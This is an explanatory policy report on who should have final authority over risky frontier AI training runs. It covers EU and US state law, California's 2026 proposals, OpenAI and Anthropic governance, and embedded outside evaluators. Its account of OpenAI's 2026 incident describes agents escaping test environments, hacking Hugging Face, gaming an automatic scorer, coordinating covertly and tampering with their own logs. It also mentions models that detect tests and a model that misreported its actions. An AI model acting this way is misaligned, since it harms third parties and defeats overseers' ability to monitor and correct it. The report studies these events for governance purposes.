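# Who should have the final say over risky AI training experiments

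## What counts as a risky training experiment and what the law requires now

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make these models by running very large computations in data centres for months. They then test the models and use them in-house before selling them. A risky training experiment is a training run, test or internal use of a model during its development that could do serious harm before the model is released.

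At present, the company that wants to run a risky training experiment also decides whether it goes ahead. No public authority has the final say, meaning the legal power to make that decision without the company being able to override it. Regulators do approve certain high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches in advance, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that regulators could eventually do the same for frontier training runs. Whether they should depends first on what can go wrong during development and how much of it existing law already covers.

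### From pretraining to release

Work on a model starts with pretraining. The company passes vast amounts of text and other data through a neural network, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until the network predicts the data well. Later training makes the model more useful by having it answer questions, write programs or operate a computer, and strengthening the behaviour that scores well. Developers test the model during training, often in intermediate versions, and again when training ends. By then, staff have started using it for the company's own work, including AI research. This is called internal deployment, and it can last for months before the model is released, or indefinitely if the company never releases it.

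Pretraining creates a risk of theft as soon as it produces weights worth stealing, even though a model at that stage only predicts and takes no actions in the world. A thief can run the model on private machines, train away its refusals and avoid the monitoring that a company applies to paying customers. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached level three on a five-level security scale from the research institute RAND. At that level, a developer can probably stop criminal hacking groups and disloyal insiders. That finding is two years old, and companies have had strong reasons to improve their security since.

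Later training and testing add a different danger because the model now takes actions. Developers usually have an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, practise on an isolated imitation of a computer system. If the isolation fails, the agent's actions can affect real systems. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent left its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. The people affected by such an accident are not customers, have not agreed to the test, and may not know it is happening.

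Internal deployment brings the danger that is hardest to bound. Even without a product or customers, a company can use a model to build a more capable successor. This is called recursive self-improvement, and in the extreme case it happens without human involvement. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), led by Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats full automation of AI research as a novel challenge that could set off an "intelligence explosion". As each generation of models does more of the research, people check a smaller share of it. Tests that developers wrote for one generation have to work on a stronger one. A flaw that a model introduces into training code or data may pass to its successors.

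The dangers of a training run arise at different times, which complicates advance approval. Belfield argues for examining a run before it starts because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may already have been stolen. But this also weakens his case, because if developers cannot foresee a model's abilities, regulators cannot either, and a permit granted before pretraining would be based on a forecast. It may be better to decide later, such as when the model first gets tools or when staff want to use it for AI research. The risk of theft would already exist by then, but regulators could examine the model itself.

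### Computation as a stand-in for danger

Legislators needed some way to single out the runs that matter before anyone knows what the model can do, and they settled on the amount of computation. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a legal duty applies. An operation is one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

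C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For each token the network spends about two operations per weight on making its prediction, and the algorithm spends about four more on working out how to correct it. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just over the European Union's threshold of 10^25, and about an eighth of the 10^26 that California, New York and Illinois use. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25, so a model now more than three years old already falls on opposite sides of the two lines.

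A computation threshold appeals to governments because a company knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, and only a few companies can reach the threshold, so smaller developers avoid the paperwork. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals assume more computation will remain the main route to more capable models. He concedes that they would lose much of their appeal if methods that need less computation caught up.

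Compute thresholds have another weakness, which may be more serious for the question of who should have the final say: computation measures a model's size but is a poor measure of the danger of a particular experiment. Testing an agent in a poorly contained environment may take very little computing, and so may letting a finished model direct a research project. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to identify the companies and models worth watching, but it doesn't help much in deciding which experiments to veto.

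### To build, to check, to advise, to stop

Arguments about AI oversight often fail to distinguish four powers that different bodies can hold. The power to build is control of the chips, data and staff needed to start a training run. The power to check is the ability to obtain documents, test the model and question the people who made it. The power to advise is the ability to make recommendations that the decision-maker is free to ignore. The power to stop is the ability to issue a stop order, a binding instruction to halt a model's training, internal use or release.

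People use "oversight" for any of the last three, so an announcement of new oversight can mean very little. An evaluator who tests a model and finds it dangerous can't halt the work without persuading someone who has the power to stop it. A regulator who can stop a run but can't check it has to rely on the company or the press to learn of the danger.

A final say can also take the form of a permit system, where a run waits until the authority agrees, or a stop-order system, where the run goes ahead unless the authority objects. When the authority is slow, short of staff or badly informed, a permit system holds up harmless work and a stop-order system lets dangerous work through.

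Whoever holds such a power must be accountable for it. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) borrows Mark Bovens's three-part test for accountability: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences if the justification is bad. A company that publishes a long safety report meets the first condition, but it fails the other two if nobody can make it answer questions about the report. Rost adds that overseers must be able to evaluate what they oversee. This condition is especially important in AI, and Rost notes that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour during it.

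Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions, not just the power to enforce them. Rost's version of the test for legitimacy is whether the decision-maker gives public reasons that the people bound by the decision could reasonably accept. An AI company clearly has the power to start a dangerous training run, but it is much less clear what gives it the right to impose the risk on strangers. A government that blocked a run without giving reasons would fail the same test, so giving the decision to a government does not by itself make it legitimate.

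The main questions about any arrangement, from a company's own safety committee to an international treaty, are who decides, on whose evidence, and who can hold the decider to account. Current laws give officials much more of the evidence and some ways to punish a company that hides it or breaks its promises, but they leave the decision to train with the company.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes furthest. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", roughly the potential for large-scale harm across the Union, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing in advance, the Commission can receive the notice before a training run has finished.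 The Act imposes no waiting period, and the company can continue training without a reply.

Article 55 requires companies to test these larger models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains in more detail how to meet these duties. The code is voluntary, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that a company may instead comply with its three chapters in some other way. Signatories to the safety chapter write a general framework for managing risk. By the time each model is released, they must also send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. This report resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence,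 that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

The code also covers development, because a signatory promises to go on developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. The signatory itself decides whether they are. The AI Office receives its reasoning and can challenge it, but the company does not have to wait for the office's approval.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Under Article 93 of the Act, it can also require a company to reduce a risk, or to withdraw or recall a model. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, known as the digital omnibus, but these mainly concerned the timetable for "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring software,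 and the August date for general-purpose models did not change. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office still moved quickly. Mätzler writes that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for companies whose models carry systemic risk. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from TIC's en la Web, reports that the requests went to more than thirty companies under Article 91 of the Act and that a misleading answer can bring a fine. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's incidents because the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or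 even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers such a remark new for Brussels in connection with actual incidents. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet restricted or recalled any models.

It is also unclear whether the Act applies to what happened. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt about models that escape a test environment, and the text of the Act supports both sides. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is put on the market, which on a plain reading exempts laboratory tests of an unreleased model. But Article 55 refers to systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, which makes little sense if development is wholly outside the law. The exclusion does not apply to testing in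 real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate exercise to gather data, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

One way to reconcile the provisions is to read the duties as covering a model's whole history once the company has put it on the market. That reading would cover a model that goes on sale after a dangerous test, but not one that the company keeps for its own research, where recursive self-improvement is the main worry. Even on a generous reading, a recall would not apply to a model still in training, because that model is not yet on the market. An order to reduce risks might apply during training, but no court has said so.

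### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have frontier AI laws, while Congress is considering bills but has passed none. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, came first and was the template for the others. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework that describes how they handle catastrophic risk. The National Law Review notes that they must also publish a transparency report by the time they deploy each new model.

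These laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The definition includes risks from developing and storing a model, so it covers harm before release. The duties are narrower than the definition. California's lawmakers set no safety standard for companies to meet. The bill only required developers to "explain whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks", in the words of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

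SB 53's rule on internal use is the part of the law that comes closest to covering risky training experiments. Every three months, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models in-house. Officials may learn from a summary, some weeks late, that a company considered an internal use risky and went ahead. The public won't learn this from the state, because the California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law to protect trade secrets and public safety.

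New York and Illinois added to this pattern without changing its core. The differences matter mostly for who sees what, and how soon.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Filing needed to develop a frontier model | None | Disclosure statement | Disclosure statement |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
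| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from January 2028 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In practice, New York's disclosure statement is closer to a business registration than a licence to train. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file and its share of the state's costs paid. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if its ownership or other details change, so one filing can cover any number of training runs. Still, developing a model without the paperwork is an offence in itself in New York, which is not the case in California. A later legislature could require more in the statement, such as a risk assessment.

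Illinois requires a yearly audit, which brings an outside reviewer into the process for the first time. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the audit as having no counterpart in the other two states. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's rules on frameworks, but does not judge whether a given training run was a good idea. The Illinois Senate's version of the bill required companies to describe how they review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, and how they secure unreleased weights against theft. These requirements cover the right moments and the right dangers, but they leave the review to the company itself.

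Opinions differ on whether requiring so much disclosure and so little control is a fault. In the Carnegie study, Ziosi and her colleagues defend this approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which regulating too early may entrench bad policy but waiting too long leaves people exposed. They argue that the state should first make companies produce evidence and then verify it. They do not think SB 53 is enough by itself, and they list recursive self-improvement among the issues California has yet to address. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical, arguing that the law makes companies disclose their intentions when catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capability and verified compliance.

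The defence works best for harms that build up slowly enough for officials to read the reports and respond, and is weaker for experiments that cause harm all at once. If an agent broke into a hospital's network, for example, a report due 15 days later would help prevent the next accident but do nothing about that one. Even so, the approach is spreading. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks across the American states, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

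### California's recommendations of November 2026

California has begun to go beyond requiring disclosure. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have prohibited some deployments, required audits and set up a regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School. Two years later, amid alarm over AI agents that had escaped from tests, he ordered state agencies to draft new safety plans that revived parts of the bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

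The result came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards, instead of each company setting its own. Companies would undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. They would need verified procedures for shutting their models down, and in an emergency the state could order an immediate shutdown. The proposals also include a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Part of the system for checking companies is already in law. Newsom had recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations (private, government-approved bodies that check companies' safety claims), and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

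This is a large change in terms of the four powers. Checking would begin during training, when the model is still the company's private business, and the state would hold a power to stop. But the announcement does not describe a permit, so a company would still start its run without asking, and the state would use its emergency power only after something had gone wrong or was about to. A shutdown order may come in time to stop a runaway agent, but it cannot contain stolen weights, because the thief's copy is out of reach.

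The cap on recursive self-improvement is the proposal closest to a final say over a class of experiments, but its supporters and the governor's office describe it differently. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organisation that works on AI law, praised the report for including a ban, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The governor's office, however, describes an authority to cap. The most important difference for accountability is who decides. Under a ban, the legislature decides once, in public, and officials enforce the decision. Under an authority to cap, officials decide how much self-improvement is too much, probably on evidence that comes mostly from the companies, so somebody must be able to question their judgement.

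The recommendations are not currently binding. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America, whose text comes from the governor's office and quotes only supporters. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside auditing of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use his existing powers.

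## Decisions left to the company: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Until legislators act on proposals like California's, AI companies train and test their models under rules they write themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish such rules, and in 2026 both made decisions that outsiders can examine. OpenAI let a test continue, and it ended in an attack on another company. About two months later, OpenAI shelved a new model that had done badly in safety tests. Anthropic delayed the start of a training run.

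### Who can say no

OpenAI sets out its rules on catastrophic risk in its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides, and may reject the group's advice. The board can reverse that decision. The framework mostly covers models that are about to go into use, and it requires safeguards during development only for models in its most dangerous category. An ordinary training run can therefore start without a ruling from the advisory group.

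When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the board's Safety and Security Committee could halt a model's release, even if the model met the framework's thresholds. The agreement spells out this power for releases, but a model can do harm long before it is released. OpenAI has also changed which staff gather the evidence. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written entry in a register of AI incidents, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, in August 2026 and gave the team's duties to other groups.

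In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave decisions on training and deployment jointly to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to share their reasoning with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders without shares in the company who elect a majority of its directors. Anthropic also promised in the policy to pause training if safeguards fell behind the models. The third version, from early 2026, narrowed that promise. Anthropic now commits to delaying a model only while its own leaders judge that the company cannot show the model's catastrophic risks to be contained and that it has a significant lead over its competitors.

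A board can overrule or dismiss a chief executive, so neither Altman nor Amodei has unlimited formal power. Outsiders can do much less than the board to constrain them. Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the interests of the people their business affects as well as those of shareholders, but only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue to enforce that duty.

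Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, looked for anyone outside a frontier company who could halt its work, and found that no company had described such a person. They call a power to stop that nobody has exercised "a claim, not a fact", and suggest a test for companies that say they are in control. Such a company should name the person who decides, say when the arrangement began, publish a number that others can measure, and point to a stop that someone has used or tested.

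### The test that OpenAI let run

Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions and communicated across runs that staff meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. This account comes from *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by forty experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up.

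OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from a closed test environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff on call traced the activity to the agents and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

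According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

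About two months passed between the first signs and OpenAI's recognition of what they meant. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in the meantime OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents were using and erased the message board they had set up on it, and that the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. OpenAI has since conceded that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

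For anyone designing an authority with the final say, the decision of 27 June is the most useful part of this story. The staff on call made it during a test, without knowing what the agents would do eleven days later. A chief executive or a board committee may have the power to stop an experiment but never hear of a reason to use it. An outside regulator would have the same problem, and probably a worse one, unless the company had to pass such alerts on.

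OpenAI also found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour. Axios reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken, and some earned rewards for it. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received full credit. A model can therefore become more dangerous during a run that looked harmless at the start, so a single approval before training is a weak safeguard.

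OpenAI brought in outsiders after the event. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days in all at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on their unsanctioned message board. According to Forlini, about 1,200 agents sent 70,000 messages, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

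The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had not earned. Most press accounts said the agents were stealing the answers to a test, but they could already produce an answer to any of the tasks. Their efforts included a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. This is serious for company control because a company's main advantage over a regulator is that it can see what its agents are doing, and it sees much of this through logs.

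OpenAI set limits on the investigation. Wijk and colleagues list 26 June to 13 July as the dates in scope, while Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, the days on which the transcripts it supplied were concentrated. Both periods exclude late May, when the earliest and easiest chance to intervene arose, and the public knows about that chance only because OpenAI chose to describe it. METR still praised the company's openness as a good precedent. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

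The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the immediate lesson of the incident is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026, the announcement of the panel's brief). The panel's more serious concern is that training itself can leave agents with aims that nobody gave them and a readiness to break safety rules on purpose and cover it up. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it finds that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people could stop more capable agents.

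Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel presents corporate misbehaviour as a technical mystery and neglects ordinary corporate liability, which has a long record. They have a point, since people saw the warnings and let the test go on. But the two diagnoses are compatible, and both weaken the case for company control. If OpenAI was careless, somebody should have been able to make it take more care. A careful company might have had the same accident if the training methods themselves are at fault. Anthropic's experience gives this second possibility some support. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

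Public officials got involved only afterwards. Axios reports that in August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and other states asked it to preserve documents. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking, and The Next Web points out that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover such a model.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October.

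*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other how it reported its actions. An agent that oversteps its instructions is harder to catch if it also misreports what it did, and the July incident had just shown how serious such behavior could be.

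OpenAI cancelled a planned product launch, and as far as anyone knows, no official had ordered it to. This is good evidence that a company can voluntarily give up something valuable. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit for that, but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. OpenAI chose the tests, ran them, set the pass mark and announced the result. If it had interpreted the same scores more leniently, nobody outside the company could have made it hold the model back, nor could they stop it from lowering the pass mark next time.

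Shelving Astra was also a decision about release, which OpenAI made after training the model. By then any danger from the training run had passed, and the weights existed and could be stolen. Deciding not to sell a model also does not settle whether the company's own researchers may use it. The research model behind most of the July attack was never a product, so a strict release test would not have applied to it.

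### Anthropic's delay

Of the two companies, only Anthropic publicly delayed a pretraining run for safety reasons in 2026. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic mainly wanted to secure the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to alignment and related work.

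The delay comes early enough to reduce the risk of theft that concerned Belfield, but outsiders cannot check that it is real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using the same chips for later training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause announced this publicly would invite a whistleblower. Both were guessing. Amodei's paragraph announcing the delay gives its aims, but no test by which anyone else could tell when security and alignment are good enough for training to start.

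Anthropic's other measure concerns recursive self-improvement. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a small first step, and would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. The wait gives staff time to test the model before using it to develop later ones, but Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier.

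How much time do these measures buy? The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has put both through its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the median results:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid AI progress | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |

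The first figure is far smaller than six weeks, partly because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Any better training methods found in December would still be available to the postponed run in January. The pretraining delay happens once, whereas the wait applies to each new model, so the wait's effects can add up. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay, and the forecasts depend on many uncertain assumptions about how fast AI will speed up its own development. The estimate for the wait also assumes that Anthropic keeps to an experimental rule during the period when it would benefit most from breaking it.

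These figures measure only how long the delay held back capabilities. Six weeks spent making the weights harder to steal could be very valuable even if dangerous models arrived on the same date. Given Amodei's stated aims, it would be fairer to judge the delay by how much it improved security, but the public doesn't have the information about Anthropic's security needed to do that.

### The case for leaving it to companies

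A company knows its own experiments best. Its staff can read an agent's reasoning, look through the logs and ask the engineer who built the test. A regulator would have to request this information and then find people who can understand it. The company can also act faster. An engineer can halt a test within minutes, and Anthropic could postpone a run without a hearing or a new law.

Reputation may give companies a reason to use these advantages well. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He reports similar effects with customers and the media. On this view, a careful company does more good by staying at the front, where others feel they have to match it, than by leaving the field to less careful ones.

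These arguments have some merit, but the events of 2026 count against relying on them. Someone at OpenAI had seen the agents on the internet by late May, but the company took until July to understand what that meant. It could have stopped the test quickly on 27 June but did not. Reputational pressure works best on practices that recruits and journalists can see. It probably helped with Astra and with Anthropic's well-publicised delay, but it can do little about an alert that a few people on call look at and dismiss.

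Mowshowitz, a critic of Amodei's strategy, adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company in a race to the top has to keep up with the frontier to set an example there, and so pushes its rivals to build faster as well as more safely. Amodei admits this tension. The two disagree mainly about how safe the safest company is. If Anthropic's standards are nearly good enough, spreading them is worth some extra speed. Mowshowitz thinks they are "still woefully inadequate", in which case the extra speed brings very little benefit.

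### The case against

Competition is the most obvious problem. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, a company can slow itself down but not the others, so each may move faster than any of them thinks wise. Amodei describes six weeks as a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A safety measure that took six months might be far more useful, but a company that adopted it might lose its place at the frontier.

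A company that believes it is safer than its rivals can go ahead in good conscience. Roger Dearnaley, replying to StanislavKrym, imagines a developer who believes that AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well in its own hands and a 60 per cent chance in anyone else's. Stopping alone looks like a bad bet to that developer, even though continuing means accepting a one-in-five chance of disaster. If every company believes it is the safest, none of them stops. The argument depends heavily on each company's opinion of itself, and it would no longer apply if an authority could stop all of them at once.

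The people who decide whether to run a risky experiment also have a lot to gain from approving it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments lasting years. Anthropic also went public less than two weeks before it announced its delay. These incentives don't make its leaders insincere, and the delay is some evidence that they are sincere. Still, shareholders who have paid for growth can put pressure on a chief executive, unlike the strangers whose systems an agent might break into.

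In the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei himself says the government should be able to block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland expects such judgements to be contested because the science of risk assessment is still poor, and he sees "many huge problems" with giving the government this power. He supports it anyway because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public's interest.

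### Why private and public limits differ

A simple calculation shows how an honest and well-informed company could still take too much risk. The figures here are invented. Suppose that a training run is worth $5 billion to a company, and that a disaster would destroy the whole company, which is worth $500 billion. It cannot lose more than that, however much harm it does to others. If p is the probability of disaster, the run is worth doing for the company when its gain exceeds its expected loss:

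5 > p × 500, so p < 1 per cent

Now suppose that society as a whole, including the company, would gain $25 billion from the run, and that a disaster would cost society $50 trillion:

25 > p × 50,000, so p < 0.05 per cent

The public's limit is twenty times stricter than the company's because a disaster would harm society a hundred times as much as it would harm the company, while the run would benefit society only five times as much.

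| Chance of disaster | Company's expected result | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 per cent | +$4.9 billion | +$15 billion |
| 0.5 per cent | +$2.5 billion | −$225 billion |
| 2 per cent | −$5 billion | −$975 billion |

The company and the public agree about very safe runs and very dangerous ones, but when the risk is between 0.05 and 1 per cent, the company would go ahead and society should want it to stop. Making the company pay for the harm it causes cannot remove this disagreement, because the calculation already assumes that the company loses everything it has.

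The same reasoning explains why a company might make real sacrifices for safety and still do less than would be best for society. Suppose a training run has a 0.6 per cent chance of disaster, and a delay costing $1 billion would halve it. The delay would cut the company's expected loss by $1.5 billion, so the company delays out of self-interest. A second delay, also costing $1 billion, would lower the risk from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. That would cut the company's expected loss by only $0.5 billion, so the company goes ahead without it, even though it would have cut society's expected loss by $50 billion.

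The example leaves out that people who run AI companies have motives besides money and that they and their families would face the disaster too, both of which should make them more careful than the calculation suggests. Competition has the opposite effect, because a company that fears falling behind puts a higher value on the run. Stopping one company also prevents less harm if a competitor would soon do the same experiment anyway. The example also considers each run separately, but twenty runs at a 1 per cent risk each add up to about an 18 per cent chance of at least one disaster, compared with about 1 per cent for twenty runs at the public's limit. Finally, it assigns a monetary value to mass death, which many people would reject on principle.

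Its biggest simplification is to assume that everyone knows p, the chance of disaster. Nobody can measure p to within a tenth of a per cent, and a company that wants to proceed can easily talk itself into a low estimate. A public authority would have better reasons to be careful but probably worse information, and it might block useful work because officials get the blame for disasters and little credit for discoveries. With these numbers, an authority that applied the right limit but underestimated the risk by a factor of twenty would approve the same runs as the company.

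## Outside evaluators and auditors inside AI companies

A public authority could estimate the risk of a training run better if it had better evidence, but AI companies currently hold nearly all of that evidence. One remedy is to use embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would host such evaluators on a continuing basis and called on other frontier companies to do the same. A team from METR, the nonprofit that had just investigated the attack on Hugging Face, has since begun working inside Anthropic.

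*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the promise in full. The evaluators are to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. The assessment of training processes applies most directly to risky experiments. Amodei cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

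### What METR can see at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) gives the company's reasons. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read this material in private and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says they should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

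According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, six METR staff can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team can, and they have company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

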